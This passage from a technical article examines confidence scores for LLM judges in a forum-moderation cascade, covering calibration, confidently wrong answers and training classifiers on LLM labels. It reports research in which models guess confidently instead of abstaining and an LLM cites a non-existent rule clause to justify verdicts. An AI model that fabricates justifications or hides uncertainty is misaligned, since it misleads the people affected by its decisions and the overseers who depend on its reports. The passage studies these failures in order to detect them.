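Merdjanovska and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets and found that stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probabilities (0.661 against 0.623). Cook and Song tested the same model and found the opposite, with 0.703 for stated confidence and 0.772 for token probabilities. The two studies had only one dataset in common, and they calculated token probabilities differently. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probability of the label that the model wrote, while Cook and Song compared the probabilities of all the permitted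 labels.

Seemingly minor choices like these can reverse the result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held fixed the answers that five LLMs gave to four sets of questions and changed only the prompt under which the token probabilities were read. The probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 under the bare question and 0.757 under the prompt that had produced the answers. Stated confidence had 0.702, so it looked better than token probabilities in the first case and worse in the second. These were open questions, where an answer can be worded in many ways, and a choice between two fixed labels may be less sensitive to the prompt. Even so, the forum's operator should read the probabilities in the same call that produces the verdict and choose a new threshold whenever the prompt changes.

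The order of the options can also matter. Hu swapped the letters that stood for the two verdicts in twelve tests, and in four of them the model's errors switched from mostly false alarms to mostly misses or the reverse. An operator could ask about each post in both orders and average the probabilities, but this would double the number of model calls.

Written reasoning can also make token probabilities less useful as a confidence score. Once an LLM has argued that a post breaks the rule, "violates" is the obvious next word, whether or not the argument is sound. When Merdjanovska and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason first, the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.623 to 0.529, while the AUROC of its stated confidence stayed at 0.659. Reasoning doesn't always make token probabilities uninformative, though. In Hu's tests of a reasoning version of Llama, the probability of the final verdict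 still predicted errors somewhat better than chance.

The forum therefore faces a trade-off, because its moderators want to read the LLM's reasons. If the LLM wrote its verdict before its reasons, the probability of the verdict would be informative, but the LLM would lose whatever accuracy it gains by reasoning first. It could instead reason first and state a confidence at the end.

A practical drawback of stated confidence is that models use only a few numbers, which leaves few places to set a threshold. On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated just eight different values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that rejecting 23.6% of the verdicts gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but the next possible threshold rejected 39.7%. On a forum with 10,000 posts, the operator would have to defer either 2,360 posts or 3,970.

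They fix this by using the probabilities of the digits. Suppose the LLM writes "95%", but the first digit had a probability of 0.7 of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8. The expected value of the first digit is 8.7, so the score becomes 87 + 5 = 92. On the film reviews, this produced 630 different scores, and the model had to reject only 28.1% of its verdicts to reach 98% accuracy. The average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670. The method needs token probabilities, but it takes them from the stated number, so it can still be useful when the model's reasoning has already settled the verdict. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar calculation to reasoning models and reports that extra training raised its AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on material similar to the training data.

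### Overconfident judges

Roitman recounts that Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that a single fitted number can correct much of the error. Early research on LLMs found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made token probabilities less well calibrated. That was one reason researchers began asking models to state their confidence instead.

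Recent models vary too much for either finding to hold as a general rule. In Cook and Song's tests, Qwen 3.5 9B was fairly well calibrated without correction. The ECE of its token probabilities was 0.138, and averaging over the tokens that offer a choice reduced it to 0.053. Gemma 4 31B, also released in 2026, was almost as overconfident as it could be.

LLM judges have mostly erred on the side of too much confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. Each judge had to pick the better response and state its confidence. The table shows five of the models:

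| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 |

The less accurate judges were also more overconfident. GPT-4o did no better than chance, yet most of its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. Its other scores were no better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.471 for agreement across ten samples and 0.451 for token probabilities. The figures for the weakest judges are hard to interpret because some were right on far fewer than half the pairs, which is worse than chance.

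A short list of permitted answers does not prevent overconfidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's ECE on short factual questions fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when it could choose from four answers, but its accuracy also rose, from 35% to 73%. On JudgeBench, the same model had only two options and its ECE was 0.393. The likelier explanation for these differences is that a model's confidence stays high when a task becomes harder, so calibration measured on easy posts is a poor guide to calibration on hard ones.

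Confidence scores can also be too low. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that stated confidence on JudgeBench was generally too high, but that agreement across samples was too high for Llama models and too low for Qwen 32B. The operator needs gold labels even to know whether to raise or lower the scores.

### Correcting the scores with one number

The usual correction is temperature scaling. Before an LLM produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, and then converts them into probabilities. If T is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together and the confidence falls. The operator chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit the gold labels in a calibration set, a group of posts held back from training.

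With two labels, the confidence depends only on the gap g between their logits:

**confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))**

Suppose one post has a gap of 4 and another a gap of 2. Their confidences are 0.98 and 0.88 with T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.62 with T = 4. The post with the larger gap has the higher confidence for any T. If the operator defers the 3,000 posts with the lowest confidence, the same posts will be deferred before and after the correction, and the cascade will make the same errors.

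Changing the temperature does affect which posts are deferred if the threshold stays fixed. A verdict needs a gap of about 1.4 to reach a confidence of 0.8 when T = 1, and a gap of about 5.5 when T = 4. An operator who corrects the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.8 will therefore defer many more posts. Raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.996 would have exactly the same effect, so the extra deferrals are not a result of better calibration.

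Hu's measurements support this. All six moderation models were overconfident, and the best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Fitting T on half of the items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral-7B and from 0.368 to 0.118 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is still a large error. The scaling changed neither the verdicts nor the order in which the models would have deferred them.

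Hu's results also show why the operator should choose a score by its discrimination, or how well it separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. OLMo-2-7B was better calibrated than Gemma-2-9B before any correction, with an ECE of 0.127 against 0.168. But when each model deferred the less confident half of its verdicts, OLMo's error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, while Gemma's fell by half.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports an extreme case, CLM-v0.1-8B. This decision model compares each candidate answer with the question and writes no text, so its errors need not resemble those of an LLM judge. On six benchmarks, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.235 to 0.401. A single temperature of 20.1 reduced the ECE to 0.062 or less on all of them, but the model was still close to guessing, with at most 0.593 accuracy on pairs of answers. In a cascade that had to preserve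 97% of a stronger judge's accuracy, it deferred 92% to 100% of items, and deferring the same number at random worked about as well.

### When a correction changes what is deferred

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order. Suppose the forum adds the label "unclear", and the LLM gives two posts these probabilities:

| | Most likely label | Second | Third | Confidence with T = 2 |
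|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Post B | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Before the correction, the LLM is more confident about post A. Afterwards it is more confident about post B, because a higher temperature raises the probabilities of weak labels most, and post A has two of them. If only one of the posts can be deferred, the correction changes which one. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to leave discrimination unchanged, but that is strictly true only with two labels. With more than two, discrimination could improve or worsen, so an operator should measure the AUROC again after fitting T.

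Even with two labels, a more flexible correction can change how verdicts rank by confidence. Platt scaling, which Roitman describes alongside temperature scaling, multiplies the logit for "violates" by one fitted number and then adds another. The added number makes the LLM more confident in one kind of verdict and less confident in the other, which suits a model that errs mostly in one direction. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its ECE was 0.730 on harmless items but only 0.030 on harmful ones. A temperature lowers the confidence of both its flags and its dismissals, whereas an added number could make the cascade defer more of the flags. The added number can also reverse some verdicts, so the operator has to measure accuracy again.

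Correcting groups of posts separately has a similar effect. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a decision model with an overall ECE of 0.073 that was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options, partly offset by underconfidence on shorter lists. *Chinese Decision* (2026) likewise warns that a single temperature can improve calibration in some subject areas and worsen it in others, and recommends a separate one for each area the operator can identify. On the forum, the LLM might be overconfident about posts with links and underconfident about complaints. Separate temperatures would then move posts with links down the order and complaints up, so the cascade would defer more of the posts with links. Each group needs enough gold labels, though Roitman suggests that 50 to 200 labelled examples are usually enough to refit a temperature.

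If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 also means that every verdict kept has at least a 90% chance of being right. The operator can then estimate the number of confident errors without labelling more posts. For example, if the 7,000 kept verdicts have an average confidence of 0.93, about 490 of them should be wrong. The operator can also compare the LLM's confidence in a verdict with the classifier's, if both are calibrated, and defer a post only when the classifier is more likely to be right.

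These are still averages over many posts. If the LLM assigns 0.95 both to a verdict based on the imaginary clause and to a sound one, any correction that depends only on the score will adjust both scores identically.

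## Fabrications the LLM is sure of

Some of the LLM's fabrications have low confidence scores because the model was guessing and another answer was almost as likely. Others come out the same every time, with confidence scores as high as those of sound verdicts.

### Guesses that vary and errors that repeat

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of each kind. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A birthday is an arbitrary fact that no one could work out from a pattern. A model that hasn't learned the date can only spread its probability over many dates, so no single date gets much.

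Kalai and colleagues also asked the model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1. The word was in the question, so the model wasn't missing a fact. They attribute the mistake mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, because it reads text in tokens of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. An error can also recur across trials because the model learned it from false statements in its training data.

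If the cascade measures confidence by agreement across samples, it gives the birthday question a low score and defers it. The letter count gets a score of at least 0.5, because one of the two wrong numbers must have come up in at least five of the ten samples.

Random guesses can look consistent once they are turned into verdicts. Suppose the question is whether Kalai's birthday falls in autumn. It does, but all three invented dates lead to "no", so the wrong verdict is unanimous. On the forum, the LLM might invent a different clause in each of ten samples and still conclude "violates the rule" every time.

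### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that training produces false statements even if every training text is true. Their proof compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of recognising one. In the recognition task, half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the language model accepts those to which it gives enough probability. Its own rate of wrong answers then has a lower limit:

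**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ**

The fraction compares the number of valid answers to a question with the number of wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. The fraction is tiny for birthdays, because each has 364 wrong dates. δ is usually small in a base model, the text predictor before any training as an assistant. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

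This limit is almost uninformative for the forum's verdicts. Each verdict has one right label and one wrong one, so the fraction equals 1 and cancels the first term even when the model recognises valid answers no better than chance. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. With two options, the error rate is at least that of the best classifier the same family of models could provide. These errors are more like the letter-count example than the birthday one.

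Kalai and colleagues also argue that grading encourages models to guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing, so developers who train for high scores train their models to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

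*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, while one with an 80% chance scores −1. Answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 90%. A deferral threshold of 0.9 applies the same cut-off outside the LLM. The LLM still has to choose a label, but the cascade treats a choice with confidence below 0.9 as "I don't know".

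The argument about grading explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but its confidence score may still be low, in which case a cascade can catch even a fluent guess. However, training may make the score less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

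Some newer tests do penalize wrong answers. One is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first for accuracy, at 67%, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, and has an overall score of 43. If each wrong answer cancels a right one in that score, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 70%, so it would usually have guessed when it didn't know the answer.

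MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines almost everything it doesn't know, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. A high rate also doesn't show how many errors a cascade would keep rather than route to the classifier, because the test counts a wrong answer the same whether the model's confidence was 0.55 or 0.95.

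### Certain errors about facts the model knows

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how certain models are when they get a known fact wrong. They used two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and open-weight models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered each question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. Simhi and colleagues counted the answer as known only if all six attempts were right.
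2. They asked the known questions again after a different introduction. In one version, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, faced a hard test on which guessing was better than leaving a blank.
3. If the model now gave a wrong answer, they recorded how certain it was.

The study measured certainty in three ways. The simplest was the probability of the answer's first token. Another was the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. The third, semantic entropy, required sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. The more the answers spread over different meanings, the less certain the model was.

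They then looked for the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, by minimizing this sum:

**wrong answers above the threshold + right answers below it**

The researchers deliberately made the test hard for their own claim by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers are rarer in practice, and with the natural proportions the best threshold would have been lower and let more of them through. Even with this harder test, between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold.

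Instruction-tuned models hallucinated with higher certainty. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a token probability of 0.5 or more. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more, so a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted them without sending them to the classifier. Gemma-2-27B made errors with about the same certainty as the smaller Gemma-2-9B, or slightly higher.

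If certainty were just a noisy signal, some wrong answers would exceed any threshold by chance, and a different introduction should make the model certain about different errors. To test this, Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of errors the model was certain about under two introductions, meaning the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen hallucinations. The overlap was significantly greater than chance for all six models, on both sets of questions and with all three measures.

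Two objections remain. The introductions were odd, and the one about Alice and Bob contained deliberate spelling mistakes and invited guessing. Six right answers may also show only that a model can produce a fact in one setting. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers, address both. They sort hallucinations by whether the model has the correct answer and by how certain it is:

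| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the correct answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model lacks the correct answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A cascade defers the errors in the right-hand column and keeps those in the left-hand one.

To answer the first objection, they wrote 56 ordinary prompts, which human raters judged more neutral than prompts meant to mislead. Between 9% and 43% of the errors about known facts still came with high certainty. Telling the model to be truthful didn't prevent such errors. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

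To address the second objection, they used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards those that accompany true answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already knows the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts and 5% to 7% of the other errors. The difference supports distinguishing the two kinds of error, though steering also failed to correct most errors about known facts.

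The figure of 10% to 40% covers only errors about facts the model knows. It leaves out the uninformed guesses that a cascade would also keep, so it isn't the share of all errors that would get through. The study also used small models that stronger ones have since replaced. Still, it shows that confident errors can be a stable feature of a model that more samples or a better threshold won't remove.

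### From answering questions to giving verdicts

An LLM judge is usually given the item it has to judge, so it may not need to recall anything. Cook and Song's fact-checking prompt, for instance, gives the model the evidence for each claim and tells it to use nothing else. They argue that uncertainty in classification is therefore much more likely to come from ambiguity than from missing knowledge, but they don't test this assumption.

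Many judging tasks do depend on recalled facts:

- Marking a chemistry answer without a model solution requires chemistry.
- Checking a claim without supplied evidence requires knowledge of the subject.
- Screening medical advice may require knowing which drugs are dangerous together.
- On the forum, a post that says only "get Nightglass here" is a violation if Nightglass is a cheat program and harmless if it is a screen filter.

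In the last case, the LLM may guess, or it may confidently confuse the two programs. The operator could add a list of known cheat programs to the prompt, so the LLM only has to look up the name.

Supplying the facts won't prevent every fabrication. In the running example, the prompt already includes the forum's rule, yet the LLM cites a clause that the rule doesn't contain. Kalai and colleagues class the letter count as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the user's prompt, and the imaginary clause is one too.

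Cook and Song's results also show that an LLM can be highly confident in wrong labels when the task depends little on recall. Gemma 4 31B mislabelled about a fifth of their items, and the probabilities it gave those labels tended to be only slightly lower than the ones it gave correct labels. For a cascade that sorts posts, this is more direct evidence than the studies of trivia questions.

### The limit set by confident errors

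The accounting rule turns the share of confident errors into a limit on the whole safeguard. Suppose the LLM makes *E* errors, the cascade keeps a share *k* of them, and the classifier makes *D* errors on the deferred items. The final number of errors is *kE* + *D*, which means:

**share of errors removed = 1 − k − D/E**

Since *D* can't be negative, the cascade can remove at most 1 − *k* of the LLM's errors. If the LLM makes 1,500 errors in 10,000 posts and the cascade keeps a fifth of them, 300 remain even with a perfect classifier. If the classifier makes 400 errors on the deferred posts, 700 remain, and the cascade has removed only 53% of the errors instead of the possible 80%.

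An operator can use the limit to judge when more work on the classifier is pointless. One who can tolerate 500 errors could reach that target by halving the classifier's 400, but one who can tolerate only 200 has to lower *k*, because no classifier can reach that target.

Raising the threshold lowers *k*, but it also defers more correct verdicts. Where confident errors score as high as correct verdicts, the threshold can't separate them. The deferred posts contain none of these errors, so the operator can estimate *k* only by checking some of the kept verdicts against gold labels, for instance through random audits.

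### Other reasons to defer a verdict

A cascade can also defer a verdict for reasons unrelated to the LLM's confidence. In the running example, the LLM keeps 7,000 verdicts, 500 of which are wrong. An additional trigger is useful if it defers many of those 500 without also deferring too many of the 6,500 correct verdicts.

**Disagreement with another model.** The operator can have a second LLM judge the same posts and defer those on which the two disagree. In their follow-up, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on facts that both knew. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, only 9% to 16% were missed by both. If the two made equally many errors, each shared about 17% to 28% of its errors with the other. For one model under two kinds of prompt, the corresponding figure was 45% to 64%. Another model should therefore expose more of these errors than a reworded prompt.

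Suppose the other LLM is wrong on a quarter of the 500 confident errors and on 5% of the 6,500 right verdicts. It then disagrees with 375 of the wrong verdicts and 325 of the right ones. The cascade defers those 700 posts too, which leaves 125 confident errors.

That example is optimistic because the comparison between models excluded facts that either one lacked, and models trained on similar text may well share gaps and false beliefs. Two models that are both wrong about a two-label verdict also always agree, whereas they could give different wrong answers to an open question. If the other LLM were wrong on 80% of the confident errors, the trigger would find only 100 of them.

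The trained classifier can't usefully serve as the other model here. If it agreed with the LLM, their shared label would stand, and if it disagreed, the post would go to the classifier. The cascade would always return the classifier's label, so the operator could leave out the LLM. Disagreement with the classifier is a useful trigger only if a third judge, such as a moderator, then decides the label.

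Calling a second LLM for every post costs money, which is a reason to call it only when the first is unsure. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to detect hallucinated answers. It samples ten answers from an LLM and measures how far they contradict one another. If they are very consistent, it accepts the answer, and if they are very inconsistent, it reports a hallucination. If they fall in between, it samples answers from a verifying model and compares them with the first model's. The system therefore accepts an error that the first model repeats in every sample, without consulting the verifier.

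In Xue and colleagues' experiments, consulting Llama-3-70B as a second model raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations by at most 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the set of questions. Getting 95% of that gain required consulting it on 72% to 87% of the questions, and even 70% of the gain required 40% to 49%. They rightly present this as a saving, but it also means that a system that consults the verifier only on a narrow band of uncertain answers misses much of the benefit. They also found that existing self-consistency methods scored close to the best that a trained network could achieve with the same information, so a better formula for measuring agreement is unlikely to expose consistent errors.

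The operator can require the LLM to copy out the clause it applies and the words in the post that break it. An ordinary program then searches for both quotations. If the LLM quotes the imaginary clause, the search fails and the post is deferred, even if the LLM's confidence is 0.99. This check takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

The check doesn't catch cases where the LLM quotes a real clause and real words but misreads them, for instance by taking "don't download this cheat" for an offer. A verdict of "does not violate" is harder to check because there may be nothing to quote. The program should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, or it will defer many sound verdicts over trivial copying mistakes.

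**Always deferring a high-stakes label.** If a "violates" verdict leads to a permanent ban, the operator may decide that the LLM's word is never enough. This is the one-sided exit applied according to the harm a mistake would do. The table compares both one-sided exits with the disagreement trigger:

| Extra trigger | Extra posts deferred | Confident errors among them | Confident errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
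| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Another LLM disagrees (optimistic case) | 700 | 375 | 125 |
| All "violates" verdicts | 1,000 | 300 | 200 |
| All "does not violate" verdicts | 6,000 | 200 | 300 |

As with any deferral, the classifier has to make fewer mistakes than the LLM on the extra posts. For the 1,000 "violates" verdicts, that means fewer than 300 mistakes.

An operator who runs an open-weight LLM can train a probe to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. Simhi and colleagues found that probes caught more high-certainty errors than methods based on certainty or special prompts. The comparison partly favours probes, because it used errors that certainty measures had already missed. Giving these errors more weight in training improved the probes' results further. To train such a probe, though, the operator first has to find examples of the LLM's own confident errors by other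 means.

### Right verdicts on invented grounds

When the LLM cites the imaginary clause against a post that links to cheating software, the label is still correct. The LLM's confidence in the label should therefore be high, but that confidence does not measure whether the reason is real.

Suppose, for example, that when sampled many times, the LLM cites the real prohibition on links 60% of the time, cites the imaginary clause 36% of the time, and dismisses the post the remaining 4%. Its confidence in "violates" is 0.96, but more than a third of the explanations behind that label are false. Calibration on gold labels doesn't reveal the problem, because all of those verdicts match the gold label.

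The invented reason matters even when the verdict is right, because a member who appeals against a ban will receive an explanation that cites a non-existent rule. The LLM may also apply that rule to a post where it leads to the wrong label, such as the complaint about an opponent's aiming program. A false explanation for a right verdict can therefore be an early sign of confident errors elsewhere.

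Searching for the quoted clause works here too, since it tests the reason rather than the label. The operator can also sample several explanations and compare their reasons. If ten samples give the same label but four different reasons, that suggests the LLM is inventing its justification. Sampling will miss a clause that the LLM invents in the same words every time, but the text search will catch it.

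A more thorough remedy is to make the reason part of the verdict. The permitted labels could be "offers cheating software", "links to cheating software" and "neither", instead of "violates the rule". The LLM can then give only a listed reason, and it divides its probability among the labels, so doubt about the reason lowers the confidence score. The gold labels must also record the reason, which makes each one slower to produce. But the operator can train the classifier on the same labels, and the classifier will then give a reason that a moderator can compare with the post.

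If the labels remain "violates" and "does not violate", the operator shouldn't attach the LLM's explanation to the classifier's label, even when the two models agree. The classifier may have flagged the post because of its link, while the LLM's explanation cites a clause that doesn't exist.

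## Training the classifier without passing on the LLM's errors

The classifier can correct the LLM only if it hasn't learned the same mistakes. An operator can pass those mistakes on by training the classifier on labels that an LLM wrote, by giving it the LLM's verdict or explanation as an input, or by letting the LLM choose the training posts. Training on gold labels prevents the first of these problems but not the other two.

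### Training labels written by an LLM

Suppose the forum's operator has 100 posts in which members complain about opponents who use a named cheat program, and none of the posts breaks the rule. If an LLM mislabels 20 of them at random, the classifier gets 80 examples of "does not violate" and 20 of "violates", so its best prediction for such a complaint is still correct. If the LLM instead applies its imaginary clause to all 100, the classifier gets only examples of "violates". It then learns the imaginary clause as readily as a real one, and more labels from the same LLM reinforce it.

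*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls the first kind of mistake random error and the second systematic error. LLM labels can contain a lot of systematic error. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which compared an LLM's labels with human ones on about 7,800 texts, the LLM labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and only 270 hateful texts as harmless. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, erred in the opposite direction and labelled too few texts as abusive.

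Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much the kind of error matters. They trained Laya, a decision model, on 2,818 short messages with labels such as the department that should handle a request. They then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and tested each version on the same 1,065 messages:

| Wrong labels in the training data | Accuracy |
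|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, chosen at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, always the option most easily confused with the right one | 79.4% |

At 20%, the consistent errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the 2,818 labels with consistent errors were only as useful as about 455 clean ones. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, and an LLM wrote the "clean" labels too. The experiment also leaves out errors that depend on what an individual message says, such as those caused by the imaginary clause, which affects only complaints that name a cheat program.

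Training on LLM labels became popular because it is cheap and the loss in quality looked small. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, repeated 14 classification tasks from published social science. They estimated that GPT-4 could label 1,000 texts for $15, while a trained assistant would cost $187. The table gives median results across the tasks:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
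|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The two BERT models have similar F1 scores but make quite different errors. The one trained on GPT-4's labels flags too much, as GPT-4 does. This resemblance is useful to a researcher who wants a cheap substitute for GPT-4, but it is a defect in a cascade, where the classifier's purpose is to be right when the LLM is wrong. Pangakis and Wolken warned that a classifier trained this way won't correct the LLM's bias.

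Other studies have directly compared which items two models get wrong, since similar error rates don't prove that they fail on the same ones. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, trained models to find names in text, such as those of people or chemicals. On four datasets, models trained on an LLM's labels scored within about 3 points of the LLM, while clean labels raised the score by a further 9 to 17 points. The LLM had also missed 79% of the names that the trained models missed.

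Some of that overlap would occur anyway, because certain names are hard for any model. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle physics study, controls for this by comparing the same small models trained with and without the help of a large "teacher" model. In all 30 pairs, the model with a teacher repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. It also avoided many mistakes that the other model made. LLM labels could therefore make the forum's classifier more accurate overall but worse at correcting the LLM.

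### RoBERTa trained on gold labels and on LLM labels

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, made the comparison that matters most to an operator who is choosing between gold labels and LLM labels. They trained RoBERTa, an encoder, on the same texts with three sets of labels. One set was gold, and the others came from versions of the LLM Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The four tasks were to sort:

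- film reviews into positive and negative,
- products in an online shop into four categories,
- sentences from party manifestos by whether they concern the past, the present or the future,
- tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither.

They used up to 5,000 training texts per task and trained each classifier five times. Each cell below gives the average accuracy, followed by the share of test items that received the same label in all five runs.

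| Task | Gold labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% / 90% | 93.3% / 90% | 93.0% / 87% |
| Products | 96.3% / 95% | 66.1% / 70% | 92.7% / 69% |
| Manifestos | 83.6% / 82% | 66.0% / 50% | 71.5% / 30% |
| Tweets | 91.1% / 89% | 86.9% / 47% | 83.9% / 77% |

On the easy film reviews, the source of the labels made little difference. On products, labels from the 3B model lowered accuracy by 30 points. The 7B model's labels recovered most of that loss, but almost a third of the products still changed category in at least one run. An operator who looked only at the average accuracy of 92.7% would miss this instability. With the same instability on the forum, whether a borderline post led to a ban could depend on which training run produced the classifier.

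A larger labelling model didn't always help. On tweets, the 7B model's labels produced a less accurate classifier than the 3B model's did. Training on LLM labels reduced performance most on rare categories. When the 7B model's labels replaced gold labels, macro-F1, which weights every category equally, fell from 79.4 to 60.6 on manifestos and from 75.2 to 56.5 on tweets. Lu and Smith found that the LLM and the classifier trained on its labels both did badly on the rare categories, and on most forums violations are rare.

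The gap between gold and LLM labels also persisted as the training sets grew, because accuracy levelled off early with LLM labels. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

**error ≈ distance from the truth to the LLM's labels + distance from the LLM's labels to the classifier**

They measure both distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose 5% of posts that name a cheat program break the rule, but the LLM labels 90% of them as violations. A classifier trained on 50 such posts might estimate 84% or 95%, while one trained on 50,000 would estimate very close to 90%. The second distance is now almost zero, but the first is as large as before, because more labels from the same LLM won't move the estimate toward 5%.

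Qwen2.5 is a small, old model by current standards, and a stronger one would reduce the first distance. But if the same LLM labels the training posts and judges the new ones, the remaining distance consists of errors that the first stage is likely to make too.

### Repairing LLM labels with a few gold ones

An operator with a limited budget might keep most of the LLM's labels and pay people to replace the worst. Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which of the 7B model's labels to replace. In the first, they ranked the labels by entropy, which is highest when the LLM spreads its probability evenly over the options, and replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25%. In the second, they had the LLM label every text several times with different examples in the prompt, and replaced the label wherever its answer changed.

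| Task | 7B labels, unrepaired | Most uncertain labels replaced | Changing labels replaced | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Products | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Manifestos | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Tweets | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Replacing the most uncertain labels barely improved accuracy overall and slightly lowered it on three of the tasks. Macro-F1 rose by about 2 points on manifestos and 5 on tweets, so the rare categories did benefit. Replacing the labels that changed between prompts closed 57% to 84% of the gap to gold labels, but it required several LLM calls per text. Lu and Smith don't report how many labels each method replaced in these results, so part of the second method's advantage may come from using more gold labels.

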